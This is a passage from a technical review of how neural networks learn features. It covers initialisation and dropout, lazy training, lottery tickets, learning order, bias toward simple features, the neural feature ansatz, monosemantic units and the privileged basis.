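Blumenfeld and colleagues then removed the random readout weights as well, setting almost all the weights in a deep image classifier to zero and the rest to one constant per layer. With fully deterministic arithmetic, the network did no better than guessing, staying at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With dropout, which silences randomly chosen units at each step, it reached 95.3%, about the same as with an ordinary random start, even at a dropout rate of only 1%. Rounding errors also separated the units, because graphics processors add long lists of numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounded sums. The units therefore have to differ somehow, but a tiny difference is enough. Blumenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy, so we can't tell from their results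 which features the units went on to track.

### Chance correlations and the value of width

A unit's random starting weight vector is already slightly aligned with any direction that the task might make useful. In d dimensions, the squares of the vector's cosines with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. With 100 inputs, that is 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

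Some random units in a wide layer start out closer to a given direction than others, and the best of 1,000 has a cosine of about 0.3 with it. This holds for any direction the task requires, so a wide layer is likely to have a fairly good starting unit for each of many features. But the returns diminish quickly. The best of a million units has a cosine of only about 0.45, and reaching 0.9 through width alone would take roughly 10³⁷ units, so close alignment has to come from training.

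In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) proved that gradient descent can turn these weak correlations into strong ones. Their inputs form four tight clusters. The two at opposite points μ₁ and −μ₁ have the label +1. The other two, at μ₂ and −μ₂, lie at right angles to the first pair and have the label −1. No weighted sum of the inputs can separate the classes better than guessing. They train a two-layer ReLU network whose readout weights stay fixed, half of them positive and half negative.

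Suppose a unit has a positive readout weight and its starting weights happen to correlate slightly with μ₁, so that it is on for 60% of the examples around μ₁ and 40% of those around −μ₁. These examples all have the same label, so they push the unit's weights by an amount proportional to 0.6μ₁ − 0.4μ₁ = 0.2μ₁. If the unit had been on equally often for both clusters, the pushes would have cancelled. A unit whose starting weights correlate slightly with −μ₁ moves towards −μ₁ instead. Which cluster a unit comes to track therefore depends on the sign of this chance correlation.

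When the starting weights are small and the learning rate is large enough, a single step raises the cosine of most units with one of the cluster centres from about 1/√d to a constant independent of d. Frei and colleagues call this random feature amplification. Further steps strengthen the units and keep their unwanted component along the other pair of clusters small. The network then classifies new examples almost as well as possible, even if a small constant fraction of the training labels are wrong. The layer only has to be wide enough that it is likely to start with enough suitable units.

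This proof requires tight clusters. In other problems, most of the training can pass before a unit's alignment rises much above chance. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) analyses targets that depend on a single direction in the input. A unit's alignment with that direction starts at about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and grows rapidly only after it passes a critical level. Once the unit is weakly aligned, strong alignment takes a number of further steps proportional to the logarithm of d.

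Extra units also help protect against unlucky starting weights. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained to imitate another network, with the readout weights fixed. Early in training, several units can align with the same unit of the network they imitate. ReLU networks can remain stuck in a poor arrangement, with some units pointing the wrong way, but earlier work found that a few extra units can overcome this.

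### How the size of the starting weights affects movement

A network can fit its training examples while its units still respond to much the same inputs as at the start. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training and define it by comparing a network with its linearisation. The linearised output is the starting output plus, for each weight, the change in that weight times the rate at which the weight affected the output at the start. Any network follows nearly the same path as its linearisation for the first few steps, and training is lazy if this continues until training stops. In the linearisation of a ReLU network, each unit is active for exactly the same inputs as at the start.

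For squared error, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when the following number is far below 1:

κ = (distance from starting output to target) × (curvature) / (slope)².

The slope measures how strongly the output responds to the weights, and the curvature measures how quickly that response changes as the weights move. If the slope is steep, a small movement is enough to fit the data, and if the curvature is also low, that movement hardly alters the units' effects.

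The size of the starting weights matters because of this ratio. If all the starting weights of a two-layer ReLU network are ten times larger, a given change in any weight has ten times the effect on the output. The weights then have to move only a tenth as far, which is a hundredth as far relative to their size. (This assumes that the starting output stays near zero. One way to arrange that is to pair each unit with a copy that has the opposite readout weight.)

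Feature learning is training in which hidden units change what they respond to. Frei and colleagues measure it by dividing the change in a layer's activations on an example by the size of the activations at the start. This ratio tends to zero as training becomes lazier, but in their cluster problem it stays above a fixed constant. The ratio would also rise if every unit only responded more strongly, so a high ratio does not prove that the units' selectivity has changed. Showing that a unit has learned a feature also requires evidence that its direction or its pattern of responses has changed.

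Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 20 ReLU units on 15 two-dimensional examples labelled by a network with three units. The 20 units moved to the directions of those three when the starting weights were small, but moved only a short distance when they were large. Training loss was almost zero in both cases, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence that the hidden units have come to track the features that produced the labels. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 units, predictions on new inputs became worse as the starting weights were made larger, until they were as poor as the linearised model's.

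Other experiments show the same effect of scale. *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers* (2021) reports on a network of 100 units trained on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.001 led to two tight clusters of units, while a standard deviation of 30 led to none.

Chizat and colleagues also made large image classifiers lazy by multiplying their output by ten million. In these networks, essentially every unit was on for the same inputs after training as before. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower:

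| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Missing features explain at most part of the gap. The lazy networks did not fit even their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a numerically difficult optimisation problem. Other methods with fixed random features had reached 84.2% on the same test. The experiment with 20 units is better evidence about features, because both of its networks fitted the data.

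Width can also make training lazy. If a two-layer network divides its summed output by the square root of the number of units, and the starting weights stay the same size as the layer widens, each unit has to move less and less. Dividing by the number of units instead avoids this. The networks that Tsikouras and colleagues studied divide the output by the square root, but their units still turn almost completely because the starting weights are tiny. Whether a network learns features therefore depends on the combination of width, output scaling and starting weights.

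### Lottery tickets and the race between units

Many trained networks work nearly as well after most of their weights have been deleted. To explain this, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019: a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could reach similar performance if trained alone from the same starting values. They found such subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, by training the full network, deleting its smallest weights and retraining the remaining ones from their original starting values. The same subnetworks performed worse when they were trained from new random values.

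The lottery ticket conjecture is the stronger claim that when the full network is trained normally, gradient descent selects these subnetworks by making their weights grow. It has been proven that large enough random networks contain good subnetworks, but this does not show that ordinary training uses them.

In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) explains how the selection could happen in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two output classes. The account has three parts:

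- **Alignment.** Each unit turns towards a target direction, which at first is the sum of the active inputs from one class minus the sum of those from the other. Units that start close together are on for similar inputs, so they come to share a target.
- **Unlocking.** A unit far from its target changes direction quickly but hardly grows. As it approaches the target, its strength begins to grow at a rate proportional to the cosine of the remaining angle.
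- **Racing.** Strong units reduce the error that they share with the rest of their group. The pull on every unit in the group weakens, so units that were late to align stay small.

While the error is still large and the angles change slowly, a unit's strength is proportional to exp(k cos(δ) t), where δ is its angle to the target, t is time and k is a constant shared by the group. If two units start with equal strength and their cosines stay at 0.9 and 0.6, the second will have grown only 100-fold by the time the first has grown 1,000-fold.

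Pinson tested the account on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 units and trained on 200 images. With very small starting weights, a unit's initial angle to its target largely predicted its final strength, and the angle at step 500, just before the loss fell, predicted it very well. After training, Pinson merged nearly parallel units until 150 remained, and the loss rose by only 0.1%.

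The competition between units was less clear-cut with a conventional starting scale, and even less so with 2,000 images. In both cases early angles still predicted final strength, but merging units now affected the loss. A harder task needs more directions, so fewer units compete for each. Pinson also says that nobody can identify all the winners early, because some groups learn later than others and because target directions can change once the loss begins to fall, which lets some weak units catch up.

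This is good evidence that starting directions affect which units become strong. It is weaker evidence for the lottery ticket conjecture, because Pinson's experiments track the growth of whole units and do not retrain the strongest ones alone. The identical-start network of Blumenfeld and colleagues also counts against a strict reading of the conjecture. Its units all started the same, so none began with an advantage, but the network still matched an ordinary one. Useful differences between units can therefore arise during training, at least in that architecture.

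### When a head start compounds

When a network learns from a linear teacher, units that start closer to their target direction end up stronger, but Tsikouras and colleagues found that this advantage stops growing once the units have aligned. The teacher pulls on every unit equally, so a unit that starts far from its target direction soon becomes as closely aligned as the others.

The formula for the race leaves out this catching up because it treats the angles as constant. For the two units with cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, it gives a tenfold difference in strength that keeps widening. In the calculation for a linear teacher, where the readout weight and the incoming weights start at equal size, the same two units end with a strength ratio of only 1.4. A large gap can open only if something keeps the badly placed unit from turning.

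In the four-cluster problem, the starting weights can determine which units become strong. Unlike with a linear teacher, opposite inputs push a unit in opposite directions, so the pull depends on how unequally they activate the unit. A unit that is on for 60% of one cluster and 40% of its opposite is pulled twice as strongly as a unit with 55% and 45%. The first unit turns sooner, which makes its responses more unequal and strengthens its pull further. If it removes the error before the second unit has turned, the second unit stays weak.

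A similar competition inside a single unit can determine which feature it tracks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 23. Each unit has one incoming weight for each number from 0 to 22. Any list of 23 weights is a constant plus a sum of waves with 11 different frequencies. Before training, each unit's weights contain all 11 frequencies in random amounts. After training, each unit's weights follow a single wave, and together the units cover all 11 frequencies.

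Each frequency has a size and a phase (the position of its peaks) in the incoming weights, and a separate size and phase in the readout weights. A frequency grows fastest when its readout phase is twice its incoming phase. He et al. prove that with small starting weights, the frequencies at first grow independently, and the one with the largest starting size and the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate the unit. Their proof replaces the ReLU with a function that squares its input, but the experiments also found single-frequency units with ReLUs.

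Squaring makes the head start compound because a larger wave has a higher relative growth rate. If the phases match and the incoming and readout waves are the same size, that size grows at a rate proportional to its square. For two frequencies that start at sizes 1 and 0.9, the second has reached only about 9 when the first reaches 1,000.

Even a small difference between units can determine which feature each one tracks. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, two units first align with the same direction, then split toward different useful directions. The updates in this analysis are not random, so the starting weights alone determine which direction each unit ends up taking.

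### A function that only some starting weights can learn

The distribution of the starting weights can also determine whether a network learns at all. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied inputs of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The full parity is the product of these numbers, so changing any one of them reverses the answer. The researchers compared two random starts for the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network. One sets each weight to 1 or −1 by coin flip, and the other draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

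With weights of 1 and −1, a unit's weighted sum determines the parity. Each input either agrees with its weight in sign, which adds 1 to the sum, or disagrees, which subtracts 1. With three inputs the sum can be 3, 1, −1 or −3, and each step down this list means one more disagreement, which reverses the parity. The unit's ReLU output is only weakly correlated with the parity, but a readout can combine many such units. Abbe and colleagues prove that one gradient step on the readout weights alone gives perfect accuracy if the number of units grows as the fourth power of d. The hidden units learn nothing in this case because the starting weights already supply the feature.

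With Gaussian weights, the sums no longer fall into this alternating pattern. The gradient is then almost the same as it would be with random labels. The difference shrinks exponentially with d, so the gradient carries almost no information about the task. Abbe and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent with a particular loss (minus the label times the output) stays close to 50% accuracy unless the number of units or steps is exponentially large.

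Adding Gaussian noise to starting weights of 1 and −1 can prevent learning. Learning provably survives if the noise has a standard deviation of at most about 1/d, and fails if the standard deviation is a large enough constant. In experiments with 50 inputs and three hidden layers, all trained, test accuracy fell as the noise increased. Setting some of the weights to zero also prevented learning. This makes sense, because a unit with a zero weight on an input does not respond when that input flips, even though the flip reverses the parity.

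The full parity is an extreme case, since most practical tasks do not have an answer that reverses whenever any single input changes. Gaussian weights also work well in the four-cluster problem, which is itself a parity of two features. But Abbe and colleagues used the same architecture and algorithm with both kinds of starting weights, so their result rules out any general claim that gradient descent will find a useful feature whatever random weights it starts from.

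### Selecting features and supplying them

When the starting weights are small and the task gives each unit a usable gradient, the data determine which features the units can learn, and the starting weights determine how those features are divided among the units. In the modular addition network, a different seed would change which units carry which frequency, but the 11 frequencies would stay the same because they come from arithmetic modulo 23. With a linear teacher, a different seed would change each unit's share of the strength, but the units would still turn toward the same two directions.

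When training is lazy, the starting weights set how the hidden units respond, and the task mainly determines how the network combines those responses. The network is limited to the responses its random units already provide. A wider layer provides more of them, but it would need about 10³⁷ units to contain one closely aligned with a given direction in the space of 100 inputs. A unit that closely tracks such a feature after training therefore almost certainly did not do so at the start.

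## Which properties of the input get learned

A linear teacher and modular addition each have only a few useful features for a network to learn, but most tasks involve many more properties. Some dominate a hidden layer early in training, and others appear late or never. How strongly a hidden layer represents a property depends on how well the property predicts the desired output, how often it occurs, how simple it is to compute and how early the network learns it. These influences are hard to separate in ordinary data, because common properties are often simple and networks usually learn simple properties early. Most of the clear evidence therefore comes from artificial tasks.

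### Stronger patterns come first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves for how the weights change during training in a network with one hidden layer whose units have no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its weights change nonlinearly during training because the incoming weights and the readout weights affect how fast each other grow.

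The solution depends on the training data through a table of correlations between every input and every output. The singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together over the training examples. In an example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the inputs name a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as "can move" and "can fly". One pattern separates the animals from the plants, and weaker patterns separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

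Let u be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, which rises from almost zero to s. The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the starting weights for different patterns do not overlap in the hidden layer. Each pattern then grows independently of the others:

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)/τ

where τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The time needed to get from a starting value u₀ to u is

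t = (τ/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

For a half-learned pattern, u = s/2, this reduces to (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1). With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the network half-learns a pattern of strength 4 at time ln(3,999)/8, or about 1.0, and a pattern of strength 1 at time ln(999)/2, or about 3.5. Learning time is thus roughly inversely proportional to strength. The ratio of the two times is 3.3 rather than 4 because the stronger pattern has further to grow. When the network has learned half of the stronger pattern, it has learned less than 1% of the weaker one.

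This order depends on the hidden layer. In a network that connects inputs directly to outputs, both patterns would be half-learned after about 0.7 units of time, because each weight covers the same fraction of the remaining distance to its final value per unit of time. With a hidden layer, a pattern's growth is also proportional to how much of it the network has already learned, so a stronger pattern is learned sooner. Simulations that started from small random weights matched the formula well, and a network with a smooth nonlinearity learned the same task in much the same way. Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

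Strength is an average over training examples, so it tends to be higher for patterns that are more common or more reliable. Saxe and colleagues (2018) work this out for a category hidden in noise. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and 40 of the items form a category that shares 40 of the properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability 0.6 inside the category, and any property occurs with probability 0.2 elsewhere. Their formula gives this category a coherence of about 1.26, which is above the threshold of 1, so the network can learn it. With 30 items and 30 properties, the coherence falls to 0.71, and the network does not learn the category at all.

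Strength also determines which patterns a linear network learns when it has fewer hidden units than there are patterns. By the end of training, it has learned only the strongest patterns, as many as it has hidden units. Each learned pattern corresponds to a direction in the hidden layer, and because the solution holds for any rotation of that layer, the pattern may be spread over all the units. A fully learned pattern accounts for an amount of the layer's activity proportional to its strength. If a network has fully learned just two patterns, with strengths 4 and 1, they account for 80% and 20% of the activity.

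This process is harder to follow in a language model, where features seldom match single units. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, made it easier by keeping only the 64 largest activations in most layers. They could then watch a unit for the concept "work" form over successive saved copies of the model. Researchers could use such models to test directly whether common concepts get their units first.

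### Simple features take up more of a layer

Every pattern in a linear network is equally simple to compute, so the theory above cannot show how difficulty affects learning. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, varied difficulty directly. They gave a network with four hidden layers a list of on-or-off inputs and trained it to report two features. The easy feature was one of the input values, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were independent and equally common, and each determined one output. By the end of training, the network got both right on every test example, though in one run it took 1,000 steps to master the easy feature and 43,500 for the hard one.

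*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a layer represents a feature by the share of variance in the layer's activations that can be predicted from the feature's value. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing while the network was learning the hard feature, long after accuracy on the easy one had reached 100%.

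Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is on" as "at least one but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate results, which account for variance of their own. When the researchers also counted the variance explained by any pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. So much of the hard feature's apparent weakness arises because some of the activity that helps compute it does not vary in step with its final value.

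Frequency had a similar effect. In another experiment, features that were on in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features that were on in 50%. Some of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount, the variance it explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of examples in which it is on. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare feature would explain 36% as much even if the network represented both in the same way.

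The preference for easy features is common but not universal. In image classifiers without residual connections, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for most variance. In ResNets, which have them, shape accounted for most variance when each image showed one object, although these networks also learned colour first. With the optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, the simple network ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. In transformers that read strings of nested brackets, the depth of nesting dominated the encoder, the part that processes the input, while a simpler feature dominated just before the output.

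### Prominence and importance

The easy and hard features were equally important by design, since each determined one of the network's two outputs, but the easy one explained about ten times as much variance as the hard one. To check that the network used both, Lampinen and colleagues found the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations or subtracted it. This could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations, as expected from its smaller variance.

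A common way to simplify a layer is to keep only its top principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. With only the first two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Someone who looked only at the first two would conclude that the network identified only the easy feature.

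Single units can be misleading in the same way. In one run, the units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature were the ones that had varied most with the easy feature early on, and most of them still varied more with the easy feature than with the hard one. Labelling each unit with the feature that best explains its activity would therefore miss most of the units involved in the hard task. Lampinen and colleagues point out that many standard analyses in neuroscience and machine learning treat variance as a proxy for importance. Their results are a good reason to test importance by intervention instead.

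### Units that track a proxy

A proxy is a property that correlates with the one that determines the label. A unit's update depends only on correlations between the error and the input, so gradient descent strengthens a unit that tracks a proxy as readily as one that tracks the determining property.

An easy proxy can also slow the learning of a harder feature. Suppose the label is 1 or −1 and always equals a hard feature, while an easy proxy, also 1 or −1, agrees with it on 90% of examples, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If the network learns the proxy first, its best output under squared error is 0.8 times the proxy. The average product of the error and the hard feature then falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the readout weight of a unit that tracks the hard feature grows at only 36% of its original rate. If the proxy agrees on 99% of examples, the rate is 4% of the original. If the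 proxy always agrees, no error remains to drive learning of the hard feature.

When the network does learn the hard feature, the remaining error pushes the proxy's readout weight back towards zero. The unit can still track the proxy, however, because its incoming weights receive no update when its readout weight is zero. The linear network in the 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues goes through a temporary phase of relying on a proxy, in which it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly because it has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet birds from fish.

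Lampinen and colleagues tested the preference for easy predictors by training new classifiers on the hidden layer of a network that had already learned both features. The new label depended equally on the easy and hard features. The classifiers relied on both equally when each was a weak predictor, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more reliable. The hard feature was already available in the layer, so the difficulty of computing it cannot explain this result. More likely, later layers learn to use a strongly represented feature sooner, which would pass the bias on through a deep network.

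Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks relied on proxies, with image classifiers using texture more than shape and small language models using rough cues from meaning instead of grammar. Even random, irrelevant inputs can be weak proxies, because they correlate slightly with the label by chance. In a training set like theirs, with 4,096 examples, this correlation is typically about 0.016. Many of their units varied with irrelevant inputs, and they suggest such correlations as one possible cause.

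### Which directions the function uses

For a network with many inputs, researchers often want a summary of the input directions that matter to it. The gradient of the output with respect to the input lists how fast the output changes as each input coordinate increases. Multiplying every pair of entries in this list gives a square matrix, the outer product of the gradient with itself. Its average over the data is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

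A = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ.

For any unit vector z, zᵀAz is the average squared rate at which the output changes along z. With a linear teacher, for instance, this value is largest along the teacher's direction and zero along every perpendicular direction.

If the rows of W are the incoming weight vectors of the first layer's units, then WᵀW summarises the directions in which those vectors point. In 2024 Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes WᵀW proportional to some power of the AGOP, a claim known as the neural feature ansatz. Some relation between the two is unavoidable, because the input affects the output only through the units' weighted sums, so every gradient is a combination of their weight vectors. In *Feature Learning as Alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) attribute the rest of the relation to how SGD's weight changes interact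 with the signals that the layer's units receive, and prove that this interaction produces alignment early in training in certain high-dimensional settings.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the ansatz for linear networks with L layers. The power is 1/L if adjacent layers start in balance, and weight decay brings an unbalanced network to the same result over time. They also show that it can fail once units are nonlinear. Their example is the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. Two ReLU units without biases can compute it only if one points along each axis. WᵀW then has zeros off the diagonal, but the AGOP is

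¼ × [2 1; 1 2]

(the semicolon separates the rows), and no positive power of this matrix has zeros there. On average, the output is most sensitive along the diagonal (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from both units. Adding a third unit that points along the diagonal makes the ansatz hold exactly, even if that unit's readout weight is zero and it contributes nothing to the output.

Even when the ansatz holds, it doesn't determine what each unit does. Two units with weight vectors along the axes give the same WᵀW as two units with weight vectors along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), if all four vectors have the same length, but the two pairs respond to different inputs. The AGOP also measures sensitivity, which is different from importance. Tansley and colleagues consider functions such as x₂ + 0.1 cos(100x₁). The average squared slope is about 50 along x₁ and only 1 along x₂, so x₁ dominates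 the AGOP. But a network that ignored x₁ and output x₂ would never be wrong by more than 0.1.

### Units that specialise in part of the data

Averaging over all the data also loses information about where each direction matters. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which this information is essential. Each input has 60 coordinates and belongs to one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster, so an input from cluster 1 has a value near 1 in coordinate 1 and near 0 in the other 24. The next 25 are predictive coordinates, one for each cluster, and the last ten are irrelevant. The target is a nonlinear function of coordinate 26 alone in cluster 1, of coordinate 27 alone in cluster 2, and so on. Each predictive coordinate varies equally in all clusters but affects the target in only one.

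They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 units on 500,000 examples without cluster labels, starting from very small weights. They analysed only the active units, the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of the layer's total strength. A unit's specialisation score is the cosine of the angle between its incoming weights and the plane formed by the mean and predictive direction of the best-fitting cluster. They counted a unit as specialised if it scored at least 0.9. A specialised unit's monosemanticity score is the share of its total squared activation that comes from its own cluster.

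They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth variant of it, and with two gated kinds of unit, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated unit has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies one weighted sum by a nonlinear function of the other. To count as specialised, both sets had to align with the same cluster. The results are averages over three runs:

| Unit type | Active units | Specialised, share of active | Mean monosemanticity score | Specialised units with score above 0.5 |
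|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% |
| Baseline | – | 0% | 0.04 | 0% |

The specialisation baseline comes from randomising the direction of each unit's weights within the cluster coordinates and within the predictive coordinates, while keeping their lengths. In 5,000 such trials for each trained network, no unit reached 0.9, so chance cannot explain the specialised units. The monosemanticity baseline is 0.04, the score of a unit that responds equally to all 25 clusters.

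Multiplying the two percentages shows that units that are both specialised and active mainly on their own cluster make up about 10% of the active ReLU units and 35% to 42% for the other types. Abedsoltan and colleagues showed that the active units together retain nearly all of the network's accuracy once the readout is refitted, but this does not separate the specialised units' contribution from that of the rest. More specialisation did not always mean better predictions. The GELU network had the largest share of specialised units and a test error of 0.023, while the SwiGLU network had the lowest error, at 0.005.

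The two scores can differ because a unit's direction does not determine when it fires. A ReLU unit that points exactly along coordinate 26 has a perfect specialisation score for cluster 1. But coordinate 26 varies in the same way in every cluster, so the unit's monosemanticity score is only 0.04. To respond only to cluster 1, the unit also needs weights and a bias that keep it inactive on the other clusters. This is easier for a ReGLU unit, which can use one set of weights to detect the cluster and the other to read the predictive coordinate. That probably explains its high score. With 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, ReLU units did almost as well. Of the active ones, 22% were specialised, and 99.5% of those were active mainly on their own cluster.

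Abedsoltan and colleagues then varied the number of clusters and training examples and compared the networks with a recursive feature machine. This method makes predictions from the similarity between inputs and uses the AGOP to give more weight to the directions that most affect its predictions. It learns features, but only one set of directions for all the data. With one or two clusters, it did about as well as the networks and much better than a similar method with fixed features. With 10 or 50 clusters, its advantage over the fixed method shrank, and the networks beat both. With enough data, the networks also beat separate fixed-feature predictors that had been given the true clusters.

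The AGOP explains the difference because it is an average over inputs. When each cluster has its own predictive direction, the AGOP weights all of these directions equally and doesn't indicate which one applies to which input. The trained networks do contain that information. The researchers grouped inputs by which ReLU units contributed to the output, then fitted a separate recursive feature machine to each group. This worked better than fitting one machine to all the data, and nearly as well as grouping inputs by their true clusters.

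They also prove that, in a simplified version of the task with a cubic target, unlimited data and sufficiently small starting weights, every ReLU unit aligns early in training with the plane of a single cluster. The unit's random starting direction determines which cluster, and all the clusters are equally likely. By their formula, 196 units are enough to cover all 25 clusters with 99% probability. This result is about the units' directions and does not show that the units are monosemantic.

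The second theorem shows that, as the number of clusters K grows, a suitably constrained network can reach vanishing error using on the order of K⁷ examples. A recursive feature machine cannot do so with any fixed power of K, even if given the true AGOP. But the theorem assumes that the network finds the best fit within its constraint, and does not show that gradient descent would find it. The bound is also very loose, since 25⁷ is about 6 billion and the networks in the experiments learned from at most 500,000 examples. The experiments are therefore better evidence that ordinary training finds specialised units and benefits from them, though only in data with well-separated clusters.

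## Why features fall on single units, and why units mix them

The exact solution for linear networks holds for every rotation of the hidden layer, so it doesn't explain why a pattern would end up on one unit instead of being spread over all of them. Yet in networks trained on modular addition, each ReLU unit learned a single frequency, and image classifiers contain units that respond to curves and little else. Something must therefore make the axes of those layers, which correspond to single units, different from other directions.

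### The rotation argument

Suppose a hidden layer has no nonlinearity. Its activations are h = Wx, and the next layer computes Vh. Now rotate the activations by a matrix R, and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse rotation. The output becomes

VR⁻¹ × RWx = VWx,

which is the same as before for every input. The two networks have the same loss. They also have the same sum of squared weights, because a rotation preserves lengths, so ordinary weight decay doesn't favour either. But a feature that sat on one unit in the first network may be spread over many units in the second. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every orientation, and plain gradient descent takes the same steps in rotated form, so training has no reason to prefer the first network.

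A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately changes this. Two units can represent two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), in an aligned arrangement where each unit's activation equals one feature. A 45-degree rotation mixes the features, so the first unit receives (first feature − second feature)/√2 and the second receives (first feature + second feature)/√2.

| Features present | Aligned units, before and after ReLU | Rotated units before ReLU | Rotated units after ReLU |
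|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Second only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

Without the ReLU, the next layer can rotate the activations back and recover both features exactly. The ReLU leaves the aligned units unchanged because their activations are never negative, but it sets the rotated units' −0.71 in the third row to zero. Rotating the resulting (0, 0.71) back gives (0.5, 0.5), or half of each feature, although only the second was present. No other linear readout can recover both features exactly either. If the second feature could also appear at twice its usual strength, it would produce (0, 1.41), the same activations as both features together.

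Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis when something about the network makes features more likely to align with those axes. The layers of ReLU units inside image classifiers and transformers have a privileged basis. Word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and a transformer's residual stream (the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to) do not, so it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate in them means, although some other direction may well correspond to a feature.

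A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features align with single units. In the example above, adding a bias of 1 to both rotated units would keep them on for all four inputs. The ReLU would then have no effect, and the next layer could subtract the bias and undo the rotation. So the nonlinearity discourages some mixed arrangements but leaves others available. The optimiser and penalties on activations can also single out axes, as can sufficiently hard tasks, according to a theorem about convergence between runs.

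### Moving the axes

If nonlinearities make the axes special, a nonlinearity that acts along other directions should move the activations to those directions. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* with custom activation functions. In one network, a layer of 24 units used an activation function that applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, along 48 chosen directions that did not coincide with the units' axes.

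Bird trained small autoencoders, which pass an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits or CIFAR photographs. To make the activation function the only source of a privileged basis, Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian starting weights, and no normalisation or weight penalty. The measured layer had no activation function immediately before it, so any clustering there had to come from the learned weights, not from a tanh squeezing the activations into particular corners.

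The measurement uses a cone of directions, about 26 degrees from its centre to its edge. The experimenter rotates the cone through the plane containing two of the privileged directions and records the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. Before training, this share was very low at every angle. After training, it rose and fell with the angle, peaking at the privileged directions. The activations did not cluster around the units' own axes when the activation function favoured other directions.

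Bird changed the axes directly, so this is stronger evidence than finding aligned units in an ordinary network. However, it concerns where activation vectors lie. A vector close to one axis has one dominant unit, but the inputs that produce such vectors may have nothing in common. The peaks also ranged from about 90% of the data in some planes to almost none in others, so activations gathered around only some of the available directions.

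### Non-negative activations, sparsity and weight decay

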